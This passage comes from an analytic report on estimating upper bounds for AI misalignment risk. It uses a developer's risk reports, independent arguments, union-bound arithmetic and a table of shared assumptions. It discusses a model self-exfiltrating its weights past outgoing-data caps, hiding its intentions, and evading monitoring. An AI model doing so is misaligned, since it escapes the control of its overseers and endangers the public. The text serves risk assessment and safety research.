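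Limited planning is therefore a good reason to set lower maxima for the models a developer has tested, but the developer has to show it again for each new model. No one can say when it will stop being a good reason. Anthropic's evidence for such limits weakened noticeably between October 2025 and August 2026, so a developer would be rash to count on them for more than another year.

### Different evidence and a stated chance of failure

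Using several arguments that would fail for different reasons reduces the damage from a false assumption. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for combining such arguments. Its first argument is that any such black holes would quickly decay. If that is wrong, the second is that black holes would have to shed their electric charge quickly for those made by a collider to be dangerous while those made by cosmic rays were harmless, and this seems unlikely. If that is wrong too, the third is that black holes able to consume the Earth before its natural end would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see.

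Suppose the developer in the eight-pathway example adds a second argument for its maxima that also has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two arguments are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time and the ceiling drops from 1.96% to 0.56%. If the second is wrong in half the cases where the first is, the ceiling drops only to 1.18%.

For self-exfiltration, physical limits could provide a second argument. Anthropic's security controls include a cap on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. If the weights took up 2,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte an hour could leave unnoticed, copying them would take about 83 days. This holds whether or not the model is hiding its intentions, provided it can't disable the cap. But Anthropic says its current security standard isn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders. A model with strong covert capabilities would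 be much like one, so this evidence is weakest when Claim 1 is false.

Each shared assumption also needs a number. Anthropic calls strong covert capabilities "unlikely". If that means at most 5%, the ceiling in the example is 1.18%, and if it means at most 20%, the ceiling is 3.52%. With several assumptions, the developer can apply the union bound to them as well:

| Shared assumption | Highest chance that it is false |
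|---|---|
| Models lack strong covert capabilities | 10% |
| Monitoring is switched on and covers the places that matter | 5% |
| Misalignment does not spread between copies | 2% |
| At least one is false | 17% |

If the eight pathways together have a maximum of 16% whenever any of these assumptions fails, the ceiling is at most 0.4% + 17% × 16% ≈ 3.1%. The 16% has to cover cases in which two or three assumptions fail together, which will usually be worse than one failing alone.

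These percentages would be judgements, but reviewers could argue about them, and a developer's record provides some guidance. Anthropic has published two company-wide risk reports and has already raised a rating in the first because it had overlooked the contractor platforms. Two reports are too few to establish an error rate, but they suggest that a 10% chance of a serious mistake in the next one is not especially pessimistic.
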